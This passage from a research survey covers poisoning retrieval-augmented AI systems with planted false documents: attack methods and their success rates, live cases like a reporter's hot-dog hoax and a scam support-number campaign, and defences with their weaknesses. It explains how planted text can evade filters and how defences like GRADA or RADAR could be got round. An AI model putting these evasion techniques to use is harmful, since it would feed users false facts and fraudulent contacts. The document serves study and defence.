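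A much simpler attack, planting the false answer directly, succeeded on 40% of the factual questions with Llama 3, only 5 points below ReGENT. ReGENT's own success also fell to 40% when the influence rating was removed from its reward, and to 21% when it used a poorly trained substitute retriever. Most of the benefit therefore came from predicting what the retriever would return. ReGENT's main advantage over cruder attacks is natural text, which human judges rated 4.49 out of 5, compared with 1.50 for documents designed to take over the prompt.

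Confundo trains a language model to write the whole false text. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, started with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that was rarely successful before training. Their reward adds four parts:

R = R(retrieval) + R(answer) + R(robustness) + R(naturalness)

The retrieval part combines word overlap with the average similarity under several embedding models, so the text doesn't depend on one retriever. For factual questions, the answer part is 1 if a substitute generator gives the false answer and 0 otherwise. The robustness part rewards text that still works when users reword the question or the system processes the document in an unknown way. The last part uses perplexity to discourage text that a filter could detect.

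The risk that chunking splits a short text hidden in a long page is easy to estimate. If the text has L words, starts at a random point and the system cuts the page every C words, the chance that a cut falls inside the text is

P(split) = (L − 1) / C, for L ≤ C

A 40-word text has a 39% chance of being split when chunks are 100 words long, and an 8% chance when they are 500 words long. Chunks of 100 words would always split a 220-word ToxicRAG document into at least three pieces, which could separate the accepted answer from the story that overturns it.

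Hu and colleagues found that earlier attacks lost much of their effect after chunking, and that slightly rewording the question could halve an attack's success. In realistic conditions, Confundo was up to 1.68 times as effective as attacks designed to change factual answers. *Cordon-MAS* (2026), a study of a defence, describes Confundo's texts as also able to survive paraphrasing, reranking and the removal of web formatting. Confundo's attacker can't query the target system, so all the training feedback comes from substitutes. Once trained, the writer can produce text for a new question without the repeated testing that AdversarialCoT needs.

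### Comparing the results

The table gives ASR in per cent unless it states otherwise. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG are methods that help a generator handle unreliable documents.

| Attack | Models that answered | Planted per question | ASR | Baseline in the same study | Defences faced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuthChain | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and 70B, DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 77.8–87.0, averaged over models | PoisonedRAG, 21.7–36.7 points lower | InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, in a separate test |
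| ToxicRAG | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 4B | 1 | 61–91 | AuthChain, 53–83 | None |
| Chain-of-thought poisoning | Qwen2.5 7B; Qwen 7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 1 | 56; 61 | PoisonedRAG, 58; 51 | None |
| AdversarialCoT | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.5 | 1 | 52–80 | Its own first drafts, 21–47 | None |
| CamoDocs | Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mixtral 8x7B | 10 | 25–63, averaged over defences | PoisonedRAG, 42–46 | Seven, including TrustRAG |
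| CamoDocs, HotpotQA only | GPT-5.4-mini; Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 61.8; 55.1, averaged over defences | PoisonedRAG, 44.8; 42.6 | The same seven |
| ReGENT | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o | 1 altered document | 40–47 | The answer planted directly, 38–40 with Llama 3 | A warning in the prompt |
| Confundo | Systems that differ from its training substitutes | 1 text inside a longer document | Up to 1.68 times the baseline | Earlier attacks on factual answers | Several, and it kept its lead |

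We can't use these figures to rank the attacks, because the tests differed. The CamoDocs rates already include the effect of defences, while most of the others come from undefended systems. The system ReGENT attacked read three documents, and most of the others read five. The collections ranged from about 120 genuine passages to 8.8 million. AdversarialCoT and ReGENT could query the target, but AuthChain, ToxicRAG and Confundo could not.

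Several of these studies reran PoisonedRAG with one document, so its results show roughly how much the set-up matters. It succeeded 22% to 46% of the time in Lu and colleagues' tests and 51% to 58% of the time in the chain-of-thought study. AuthChain's margins imply that it succeeded somewhere between 41% and 65% of the time in that study. This variation is larger than most of the new attacks' leads over their baselines.

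The most recent commercial models here are GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, both smaller, cheaper models. Neither was much more resistant to CamoDocs than Qwen3 8B, which had an average ASR of 62.9% on the same questions. But with ten planted documents per question, a better model may have had little genuine evidence to use.

CorruptRAG is a better test of a single document against these models because Jung and colleagues planted only one per question. When a language model screened the documents for malicious content, CorruptRAG succeeded on 75.2% of HotpotQA questions with GPT-5.4-mini and 55.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The filter that looks for copies of the question reduced these rates to 5.9% and 2.0%. When CorruptRAG paraphrased the question instead of copying it, a language model that looked for paraphrases limited its success rate to 6.3% with Llama 3.1 8B. CamoDocs, which neither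 copies nor paraphrases the question, succeeded 72.9% of the time against the same check.

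## Planted pages and live AI search

In the laboratory attacks, the experimenters controlled the document collections. On the live web, an outsider doesn't know how many pages ChatGPT, Perplexity or Google's AI Overviews will retrieve for a question, or how they rank them. Plain false text has still reached their answers. The evidence comes from tests in which researchers or reporters wrote the false pages themselves, and from reports about pages that scammers and propagandists published.

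### An invented person and a tax rule

In *The RAG Paradox*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) made up a person called Vyrelin Drosamir and published a fake profile on LinkedIn and Wikipedia. ChatGPT and Perplexity both used the profile in their answers. The paradox is that citations, which are meant to earn the user's trust, also show an attacker which sites a system draws on and what kind of page it tends to pick.

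In their attack, a small language model compares the cited pages with the question, guesses why the retriever chose them, and writes a natural-sounding document that gives a wrong answer. The document also calls the right answer outdated, much as ToxicRAG's invented stories do.

Choi and colleagues tested this on ChatGPT and Perplexity, using only questions that the systems had already answered correctly. Accuracy after the attack can therefore be read like a RAD score, except that the systems had to find the new page themselves. The table gives percentages.

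| Questions about | ChatGPT cited the planted page | ChatGPT still right | Perplexity cited the planted page | Perplexity still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 75 | 40 | 100 | 30 |
| Rare species | 25 | 75 | 100 | 30 |
| Everyday matters | 10 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Products | 10 | 90 | 70 | 30 |

When a system cited the planted page, it usually got the answer wrong. In five of the eight comparisons, the share of answers lost equaled the share of answers that cited the page. In the other three, the loss was 70% to 80% of the citation rate.

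A planted page can cause wrong answers about everyday purchases. In response to one of the product questions, Perplexity first said, correctly, that Americans could use tax-free health accounts to pay for an Oura Ring, a wearable health tracker. After the researchers published a page about an invented 2024 change to the tax rules, it said the ring was no longer eligible.

The test was very small. Choi and colleagues report ten questions each for everyday matters and products, and five each for the other two groups. But five questions can only give multiples of 20%, and the table has 25%, 30% and 75% in those rows, so they must have counted something else there, perhaps several people or repeated runs. For the product questions, the Wilson interval for the true loss is 2% to 40% for ChatGPT and 40% to 89% for Perplexity. Perplexity was probably more vulnerable, but the test is too small to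 give a useful estimate for either.

The main results also have no comparison group. Commercial chatbots can answer the same question differently on different days, so some right answers might have changed to wrong ones even without the false pages. Asking the questions a second time before publishing those pages would have shown how many. For the invented people, the researchers had to upload the supporting pages too, so an answer counted as "right" if it repeated the first made-up account instead of the second.

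Choi and colleagues also ran a much larger offline test, with five planted documents per question and k set to five. With Contriever as the retriever, GPT-4o's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 49.50% to 16.57%. Their attack success rates call for more caution than their accuracy figures, because an attack counts as successful whenever the system retrieves a planted document and doesn't give the right answer, even on questions it would have got wrong anyway. By this count, one older attack in their comparison succeeded on 46.98% of questions, although accuracy under it rose slightly, from 47.95% to 49.39%.

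Offline evidence suggests that citations don't help an attacker very much. When Choi and colleagues skipped the analysis of retrieved pages, the average number of planted documents in the top five on Natural Questions fell from 3.86 to 3.19 with BM25, and only from 4.56 to 4.54 with BGE, a dense retriever. This comparison doesn't measure the help attackers get from citations that reveal which sites are worth targeting. Still, an operator who hid the sources would take away the user's easiest way of checking an answer, and might get little protection in return.

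### The hot-dog champion

The best-known test is a joke by Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter. He explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had received a tip that changing AI tools' answers could be as easy as publishing a blog post. In February 2026 he put an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic. It described competitive hot-dog eating as a popular pastime among technology journalists and gave the results of a made-up contest in South Dakota.

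Germain reports in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that after he published an article on his website, both tools told people who asked that he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist. This took less than 24 hours, according to India TV's account of the BBC's reporting. Retraining can't explain the change, because no company retrains a model overnight on one reporter's website. Futurism explains that the models' training data held nothing on the subject, so the tools searched the web and found his article.

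The article resembles a black-box PoisonedRAG passage, with a title close to the user's question in place of the copied question.

On 25 February, an anonymous reader posted a reply from Grok, xAI's chatbot, in the comments on *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), a post on the security blog Schneier on Security. Grok still gave the false answer, naming Germain as the reigning champion, but added that he was "self-proclaimed" and that the article was deliberately fake. A single comment is weak evidence, but the result is what one would expect, because by then a search could also return news stories about the hoax. Repeating the test today therefore wouldn't reproduce the original conditions.

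Lily Ray, who works in search optimisation at the marketing agency Amsive, told the BBC that AI chatbots are much easier to trick than Google was two or three years ago. She may well be right, but a single article isn't enough to confirm it. Germain showed that a chatbot can repeat claims from a planted page, but he picked a subject that suited the test. Nobody knows how many similar pages have had no effect, because those failures don't make the news.

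### Nothing to compete with

A retriever returns its k best passages even when none is good. For the hot-dog question, genuine pages on eating contests or on technology journalists could fill the other places, but none of them would name a winner. The planted page wouldn't have to push any of them out of the top k, because it would be the only one with an answer. The generator then either repeats that answer or abstains. Park and Lee's models usually failed to abstain when they should have.

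The model has no other champion in its memory because the contest didn't exist, and the question assumes that there is a champion to name. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's record of search interest in the topic is a flat line, which made it easy for one page to dominate.

Such a gap is often called a data void, a subject that people may search for but that few reliable pages cover. Laboratory attacks are mostly harder, because the collection usually contains the known answers to their questions. The invented endorsements and stories in AuthChain and ToxicRAG are there largely to beat correct documents, which Germain did not have to do.

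So the hot-dog case is little evidence that one blog post could change ChatGPT's answer about, say, the capital of France. It is more worrying for questions about a small company, a new product, a local official or a private person, because there may be only one or two pages about them.

Choi and colleagues' results support this explanation for ChatGPT, which lost 60% of its answers about invented people and 10% of those about everyday matters and products. They suggest that ChatGPT relies more on what it learned in training when a subject is well covered. The explanation fits Perplexity less well, because it lost 70% of its answers about products, the same share as for invented people, although the web has plenty of pages about products. Choi and colleagues attribute this to Perplexity's sensitivity to recent and retrieved content. If they are right, a data void makes an attack easy, but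 a system that gives more weight to recent content can be misled without one.

### Fake newspapers and fake support lines

Propagandists can create a void by making up an event. No genuine newspaper will have covered it, so for a while the only pages about it are false. Lawfare describes sites such as the "Boston Times" and "Flagstaff Post", which look like local American papers but are fronts for Russian propaganda. In July 2024, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten leading AI models repeated false stories linked to the same Russian operation 31.75% of the time.

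This is a real rate, unlike most figures about abuse, but it covers questions about stories that NewsGuard already knew were circulating, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary users get such answers. It also doesn't separate what the models retrieved from what they learned in training. The 2024 models are also long out of date.

Fraudsters exploit the same weakness more directly. In September 2026, the security firm Vigilance Security reported a campaign it calls Dark Sourcery. According to ilSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot*, the attackers publish fake support pages, reviews, posts and PDF files under the names of well-known companies, with contact details that the attackers control. A customer who asks a chatbot for an airline's phone number may get the fraudsters' number without seeing the page it came from.

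The firm counted at least 374 targeted companies, including Delta, Lufthansa, Bank of America and Airbnb. Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* reports that its researchers also called some of the numbers. The people who answered offered help with a flight booking or a bank account, and the conversation could then turn to the caller's card details. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* describes other cases, in which the call centre offers to do what the customer wants but charges far more than the official fee.

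Vigilance Security gains if companies take the threat seriously, because its researchers have built a system that detects such attacks and, as one of them told Globes, are working to close this gap. The calls are fairly good evidence that some of the numbers belong to fraudsters. The figure of 374 is weaker because, as ilSoftware.it points out, it is the firm's own count and not an independent census. Nobody knows how many people have lost money.

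Gizmodo covered a report by a second security company, Aurascape, of scam phone numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. Aurascape also sells AI security, so its report is weaker corroboration than one from a source with no commercial interest. Gizmodo also notes that con artists have planted fake support numbers in Google Search for years. Chatbots change the form of the answer. They may give one number and no reason to doubt it, instead of a list of ten results whose addresses the user can compare.

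The attackers in Dark Sourcery seem to succeed through volume, although the case doesn't look like a data void at first, since Delta and Lufthansa have official websites. The researchers found tens of thousands of pages with false contacts or links, and Kurir reports that repeating the same number on many sites makes a search system more likely to find it and treat it as relevant. If several retrieved pages give the same false number and the official page isn't among them, the generator has no conflicting evidence. The models tested by Xie and colleagues rarely kept their original answer in that situation. Narrow questions, such as the opening hours of one branch, probably make the attack easier, because the official site may have no page that answers them directly.

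Counts of planted pages and targeted brands don't show how often the attack succeeds. Measuring that would require asking several chatbots many times for the targeted companies' support numbers and checking every answer against the official site. The same questions about companies the fraudsters didn't target would serve as a control. The press accounts of Dark Sourcery contain no such figures, so fake numbers could appear in one answer in ten or one in ten thousand.

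### What the companies did

Most of the impersonated companies the researchers contacted replied that nobody had broken into their systems, so they were neither responsible for the problem nor able to fix it. Google classed the report as out of scope for its bug bounty programme. OpenAI closed it as "not reproducible", saying that a model's answers vary from one query to the next. This is the researchers' account, as reported by Globes.

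Google's reply is narrower than it sounds, because a company can decline to pay for a report as a security bug and still treat the pages as spam. OpenAI's reply is harder to defend, because a chatbot that gives out a fraudster's number in one conversation out of twenty has a real problem, even though most attempts to reproduce it will fail. When answers vary, it makes sense to ask the same question many times and publish how often the problem occurs.

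Google had already added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to the definition of spam in its policy for website owners on 15 May 2026. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), the update introduced no new rules and only clarified that the existing ones cover AI answers. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google may act against sites that break the rules.

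The policy applies to Google Search and does not cover what ChatGPT or Perplexity retrieves. Google also has to find a page before it can act, and thousands of copies of one phone number are easier to find than a single article on a reporter's website. Even removal may not be enough, since Globes reports that AI answers still draw on archived copies of deleted posts.

Less is known about the other developers. India TV reports that OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment when the BBC asked about their defences against spam. It also reports that researchers have noticed chatbots adding warnings, flagging uncertain answers and skipping questionable sites, but it gives no measurements.

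Nobody appears to have measured the effect of Google's clarification. Four months later, in September, Vigilance Security described Dark Sourcery as still active and listed Google's AI Overviews among the affected systems. The clarification evidently didn't end the abuse. There is no count from before May, so it is impossible to tell whether the clarification reduced it.

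## Defences and how they are tested

Google's spam policy applies to websites, but operators of RAG systems can also protect the systems themselves. They can train the generator to cope with false documents, remove suspicious documents before they reach the generator, or have the generator answer from each document separately and compare the answers. Published defences mostly do well against the attacks their developers chose, but results are more mixed in the few tests where the attacker knows the defence.

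### Training the generator

Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained two models against each other in *ATM*. The attacker, Mistral 7B, reads a question and a retrieved document, then writes a similar but misleading document. The generator, Llama 2 7B, has to answer the question correctly from a shuffled list of real and fabricated documents.

In each round, the attacker first writes several fabrications for a question. Zhu and colleagues show the generator one fabrication at a time and measure the perplexity of the correct answer, which rises as that answer becomes less likely. The perplexity is 2 if the generator gives every token of the correct answer a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of 0.1. They pair the most harmful fabrication, which produces the highest perplexity, with the one that produces the lowest. Training on these pairs makes the attacker write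 more fabrications like the harmful one.

The generator then trains to minimise

loss = −log P(a | q, D′) + α · KL( P(· | q, D) ‖ P(· | q, D′) )

where a is the correct answer, q the question, D the real documents and D′ the list with fabrications in it. The first term is small when the generator finds the right answer despite the fabrications. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, so the second term penalises the generator if the fabrications change what it would have answered. Zhu and colleagues set α to 0.2. At 0.5, accuracy on Natural Questions fell with every round.

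The table gives accuracy by substring match, in per cent, with five real and five fabricated documents. PopQA was not in the training data.

| Generator | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33.21 | 56.52 | 38.29 | 38.62 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 49.73 | 66.63 | 46.75 | 42.50 |
| After one adversarial round | 53.05 | 66.74 | 47.59 | 51.42 |
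| After two | 57.73 | 69.33 | 48.91 | 46.11 |
| After three | 56.06 | 67.93 | 48.53 | 48.92 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on question answering produced most of the improvement. It added 16.5 points on Natural Questions, and two adversarial rounds added another 8. The adversarial rounds added only two or three points on TriviaQA and WebQuestions.

The training protected less well when a stronger model wrote the fabrications. Mixtral 8x7B wrote them for these tests. When Llama 3 70B replaced it, the generator's accuracy on Natural Questions after two rounds was 48.21%, compared with 52.29% for RetRobust, a 13-billion-parameter model trained to withstand irrelevant documents.

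With few fabrications in the list, the trained generator did about as well as other models trained for robustness, so the training seems to reduce accuracy on clean questions only slightly. The main drawbacks are that training takes a long time and that the operator must be able to train the generator, which rules out most commercial models. The attacker is rewarded only for making the right answer less likely, so these results provide little evidence about an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer.

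Adding worked examples to the prompt requires no training, but Llama 3 70B still missed most conflicts when Park and colleagues tested this approach.

### Filtering the retrieved documents

PoisonedRAG's five passages for a question all support the same false answer, so they resemble one another more than genuine passages do, and a filter can look for that cluster and remove it. A single planted document forms no such cluster, so a clustering method may not separate it from genuine texts on the subject. This probably explains why CorruptRAG succeeded far more often with one planted document than with ten in Jung and colleagues' tests of TrustRAG.

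Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, designed a filter that can catch a lone document. A planted document has to be close to the question, but it is often unlike the genuine documents around it. In their tests, genuine documents had an average similarity of 0.82 to one another, and planted ones had an average similarity of 0.35 to the genuine ones. GRADA retrieves ten documents, links the similar ones and keeps the best-connected five. The strength of the link between documents i and j is

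wᵢⱼ = max( sim(i, j) − α[sim(i, q) + sim(j, q)], 0 )

The part in square brackets is a penalty for resembling the question q, and α is 0.4. Suppose genuine documents have a similarity of 0.6 to the question and a planted one has 0.9. Two genuine documents then have a link of 0.82 − 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.34. For a planted and a genuine document, the result is 0.35 − 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.6) = −0.25, which is negative, so there is no link.

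GRADA then scores the documents much as Google's original PageRank scored web pages. Each document starts with an equal share, here 0.1, and repeatedly passes its score along its links:

sᵢ = 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.85 × Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ / total strength of j's links) × sⱼ

If nine genuine documents have equally strong links to one another, each settles at a score of 0.1. The planted document receives no score through links, so it falls to 0.015 and drops out.

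The same calculation shows why several planted copies would be a problem. Two copies with a similarity of 0.95 would have a link of 0.95 − 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.23. Five copies linked only to one another would each settle at 0.1, the same as the genuine documents. Zheng and colleagues assume that a clustering step has already merged such copies, and test GRADA with one planted document per question. The table gives percentage results for black-box PoisonedRAG, with accuracy measured by exact match on a clean collection.

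| Generator and question set | ASR, no defence | ASR, GRADA | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, GRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 55.7 | 3.0 | 58.6 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5, MS MARCO | 46.5 | 8.5 | 76.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 59.0 | 10.0 | 64.3 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 49.0 | 2.3 | 50.0 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MS MARCO | 40.7 | 12.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 |
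| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 50.7 | 7.0 | 56.7 | 43.3 |

GRADA did not lower scores on ordinary questions, but it lowered them by about 14 points on HotpotQA. The passages that together answer a HotpotQA question may cover different topics, so a genuine passage can look as isolated as a planted one. The filter takes only about 0.05 seconds per question because it makes no calls to a language model.

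An attacker could get past GRADA with a planted document that resembles the genuine ones. SilentRetrieval's documents are altered genuine passages, so they should have strong links, and GRADA would probably do much worse against them.

### Several filters together

TRIS, by Bin Munir and colleagues, applies up to three checks. First, it converts the retrieved documents into vectors with a model other than the retriever, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. Second, it discards any document whose first 20 tokens largely repeat the question. Third, a language model answers the question from memory and drops documents that strongly contradict its answer, unless they contain evidence of a real update. By default, TRIS uses this slow third check only when the other two disagree.

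With five planted passages and k set to 50, TRIS lowered the ASR of black-box PoisonedRAG from 64–87% to 3% on Natural Questions, 14% on HotpotQA and 4% on MS MARCO. Accuracy under attack was within 2 points of the unattacked system's on Natural Questions and within 6 on MS MARCO, but 16 points lower on HotpotQA. Although Bin Munir and colleagues call accuracy under attack "clean accuracy", the planted passages were still in the collection, so it doesn't measure how much the filter lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

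In a test where the attacker knew that TRIS was in place and paraphrased the question instead of copying it, the check for repeated questions caught almost nothing. Without the language model's check, the attack succeeded on 32% of Natural Questions, about ten times the main reported rate. Running that check on every question reduced the success rate to 15% and raised accuracy by 18 points, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. The default set-up takes about 12 milliseconds.

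The language model's check also depends on what the model learned in training. If the model's confidence is low, the check lets the document through. This avoids discarding good evidence, but gives little protection in a data void, where the model has nothing to compare the document with. The exception for real updates is another likely weakness, since ToxicRAG's documents contain invented updates.

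### Voting with one planted document

A planted document can influence how a generator reads everything else in the prompt. Isolation prevents this by having the generator answer the question using one document at a time. The system then combines the answers, so each planted document controls only one of them.

Suppose a system retrieves ten genuine documents, of which six support answer A and four support answer B. An attacker then plants one document that supports B. Because the system still retrieves only ten documents, the planted one replaces a genuine one.

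| Genuine document pushed out | Votes for A | Votes for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that supports B | 6 | 4 | A |
| One that supports A | 5 | 5 | Tie |

A 6–4 majority therefore isn't quite safe against one planted document. A 7–3 majority is, because the worst outcome is 6–4. In general, if A has a votes, B has b votes and the attacker replaces m documents, the result cannot change as long as

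a − m > b + m, or a − b > 2m

If the planted document were added as an eleventh, as in the RAD test, A would still win 6–5. The margin then only has to exceed m.

The result also depends on how the other votes divide. If the four documents against A each support a different answer, the planted document can give its answer at most two votes, and A wins easily. But many retrieved documents contain no answer. If only three of the ten contain one, and they split 2–1, a single planted document can reverse the result.

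The inequality shows only that the answer is stable. If A is wrong, the vote protects the wrong answer just as well.

### What the proofs cover

Votes are easy to count when answers are single names, but two free-text answers rarely match word for word. RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues published in 2024, therefore combines the separate answers using their keywords or next-token probabilities. Its proof follows the same logic as the vote. If a keyword must appear in at least three of the ten separate answers, one planted document can't introduce a keyword on its own, whatever it contains. It also can't remove a keyword that appears in four or more of the genuine answers. The guarantee assumes a limit on the number of planted documents and is useful only if enough genuine documents each give the answer on their own.

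This protection can make answers less accurate and slower. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with GPT-3.5, the keyword version held PoisonedRAG's ASR between 2% and 11%, but it lowered clean accuracy from 58.6% to 48.0% on Natural Questions and from 76.0% to 59.0% on MS MARCO. On HotpotQA, clean accuracy fell from 56.7% to 34.0% with Llama 3.1 8B but rose slightly with GPT-3.5. Each question took about 12 seconds because the generator has to run once per document.

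*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the separate answers but uses them only to choose documents. A language-inference model, trained to judge whether one statement contradicts another, compares every pair of answers. The system then looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and the generator writes the final answer from that set. If two sets are equally large, the system takes the one with the higher-ranked documents. When the answers form two opposing groups, this is a majority vote, so the arithmetic above still applies. In a 5–5 tie, the group that includes the top-ranked document wins, which helps an attacker whose document ranks first.

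If the contradiction model never made a mistake, and planted documents were fewer than half, the chosen set would consist of exactly the genuine documents. For an imperfect model, Shen and colleagues prove a weaker result. Let k be the number of retrieved documents, k′ the number planted and m = k − k′ the number of genuine ones. Let ε₁ be the model's chance of finding a contradiction between two genuine answers, and ε₂ its chance of missing one between a genuine and a planted answer. For some constants μ, between 0 and 1/2, and δ, between 0 and 1, the theorem requires

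k′ ≤ k/5, ε₁ < μ/m, ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

where e ≈ 2.718. The chance that the chosen set contains no planted document is then at least 1 − e^(−O(k)) once k is large enough, which means that the risk shrinks exponentially as k grows.

These conditions are hard to meet. With ten documents, one of them planted, m is 9. If μ is just under 1/2 and δ is close to 0, the model can wrongly find contradictions in at most 5.6% of genuine pairs and miss at most 14.3% of real contradictions. Shen and colleagues' model is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70.2% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. Short answers may be easier to compare than the test sentences, but the published accuracies don't establish that the conditions hold. The limit on ε₁, the rate of false contradictions, also falls as the number of genuine documents grows, reaching 1.25% with 40.

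The theorem also assumes that genuine documents agree. A contradiction model would classify Park and Lee's two OPEC passages as contradictory, although both are genuine.

The method did well in practice. Shen and colleagues mainly tested it against prompt injection, and report similar trends for false text. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, its accuracy without an attack was 66.0%, compared with 66.6% for an undefended system. When a malicious document was ranked first, its accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 31.2% for the undefended system.

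The exact search becomes too slow for 50 documents, so Shen and colleagues instead draw 20 samples of two documents each and choose among the answers from those samples. The chance of drawing a document falls by 10% with each step down the ranking. A planted document ranked first would appear in about four of the 20 samples, while one ranked fiftieth would appear in at least one sample for only about one question in 43. The method therefore resists low-ranked planted documents largely because it rarely samples them. With Mistral, accuracy on a set of news questions was 72% without an attack, 72% with the planted document ranked fiftieth and 54% with it ranked first.

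### A guarantee about vectors

In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prove a different result. Their system retrieves eight documents, forms all 56 possible groups of three and represents each group as a vector. It then finds the group at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of these vectors. The generator receives a weighted average of that group's document vectors instead of the documents themselves.

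The proof limits how far planted documents can move the combined vector. If R is the radius of a ball that still covers a majority of the groups after the attack, the vector moves by at most 2R. The practical calculation approximates the ball and gives a limit of three times the estimated radius. The proof needs a majority of groups without any planted document. With K documents, ε of them planted, and groups of n, this means

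C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n documents from K. With one planted document among eight, 35 of the 56 groups are clean. With two, only 20 are, so the guarantee no longer holds. The main tests plant one.

The answer can still change when the vector's movement is limited. Tan and colleagues measure movement as an angle, and their average limits under attack run from about 48 to 134 degrees, depending on the model, attack and question set. Two vectors at 90 degrees have a cosine similarity of zero, so limits of this size rule out very little. Tan and colleagues write in the main text that the method doesn't need clean and poisoned documents to be clearly separated, but in the appendix they need to assume that the clean and poisoned groups are separated in order to choose a clean group.

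The experimental results are better than the proof suggests. The table gives percentages for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, with one planted document among eight.

| Defence | Mistral 7B: clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ASR | Vicuna 7B: clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 26 | 46 | 67 | 31 | 45 |
| RobustRAG | 67 | 66 | 9 | 48 | 40 | 8 |
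| InstructRAG | 38 | 26 | 13 | 33 | 10 | 11 |
| AstuteRAG | 48 | 47 | 5 | 50 | 44 | 19 |
| TrustRAG | 65 | 62 | 3 | 51 | 49 | 6 |
| PRA-RAG | 60 | 62 | 1 | 53 | 49 | 1 |

PRA-RAG had the lowest attack success rate with both Mistral and Vicuna, but RobustRAG gave more correct answers under attack with Mistral. PRA-RAG's accuracy without an attack fell by 14 points with Vicuna. Tan and colleagues describe this accuracy as largely unaffected, which is true here only for Mistral.

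ASR also stayed low outside the range covered by the proof. It was at most 2% in a test with four planted documents among 20, where slightly fewer than half of the groups of three were clean. With eight documents, PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 27 seconds for RobustRAG. With 16 documents, PRA-RAG took over a minute unless it sampled 200 of the groups rather than using all of them.

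### Weighing agreement, contradiction and rank

ReliabilityRAG treats each pair of answers as either contradictory or not. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, use the degree of agreement and contradiction instead. Each document i has a value Sᵢ for keeping it and a value Fᵢ for discarding it:

Sᵢ = vᵢ · e^(−i/k)

Fᵢ = average contradiction with the other documents, weighted by their v

Here i is also the document's rank, and vᵢ is high when its answer agrees with other well-supported answers. Mᵢⱼ measures the agreement between two documents. RADAR chooses the documents that minimise

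Σ Sᵢ over discarded documents + Σ Fᵢ over kept ones + Σ Mᵢⱼ over pairs with one kept and one discarded

Suppose a planted document has S = 0.1 and F = 0.8, and its agreement with each of nine genuine documents is 0.02. Keeping it adds a penalty of 0.8, while discarding it adds 0.1 + 9 × 0.02 = 0.28, so RADAR discards it. A standard minimum-cut algorithm finds the exact choice that minimises the total penalty.

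The table shows accuracy and then attack success rate (ASR), both as percentages, on RealTimeQA, a set of news questions. DeepSeek is the generator, and one of the ten documents is false.

| Defence | No attack | False document ranked first | False document ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 38 / 57 | 58 / 35 |
| AstuteRAG | 35 | 21 / 15 | 36 / 4 |
| InstructRAG | 73 | 29 / 50 | 54 / 14 |
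| RobustRAG | 69 | 62 / 13 | 70 / 5 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 75 | 70 / 14 | 75 / 6 |
| RADAR | 75 | 70 / 11 | 75 / 6 |

RADAR and ReliabilityRAG were practically level here. RADAR's advantage appeared in a second test, on 500 questions whose answers change over time. It adds its previous answer to the comparison as if it were another document, and updates its belief in that answer with Bayes' theorem. If the belief was 0.8 and the new documents support the old answer to a degree of 0.3, the belief becomes

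(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

In this test, with 50 documents and a false one ranked first, RADAR answered 63.60% of questions correctly and ReliabilityRAG 53.87%. RADAR's ASR was still 17.53%, about three times the 5.95% it had when the false document ranked last. The formula for Sᵢ favours high-ranked documents, so an attacker whose document ranks first benefits from the defence's weighting. The memory adds another risk, because after one successful attack the false answer becomes the previous answer and can support the next planted document.

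Chen and colleagues also tried an attack designed to avoid the contradiction check. The planted text leads to an ambiguous answer, such as "A or B" when the correct answer is A. A contradiction model is unlikely to classify "A or B" as contradicting "A", so the document's F falls and its agreement with the genuine documents rises. RADAR would tend to keep it as a result.

The attack barely changed the results. Accuracy fell by at most 2 points, and the largest rise in ASR was from 5% to 8%. One likely reason is that the generator also reads several documents that plainly support A, so an ambiguous document that gets through does little harm. However, the figures for the ordinary attack in this comparison match the main tests' figures for prompt injection, not those for false text, so the test is only indirect evidence about misleading passages. The attack also targets only one part of RADAR,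 not its weighting by rank.

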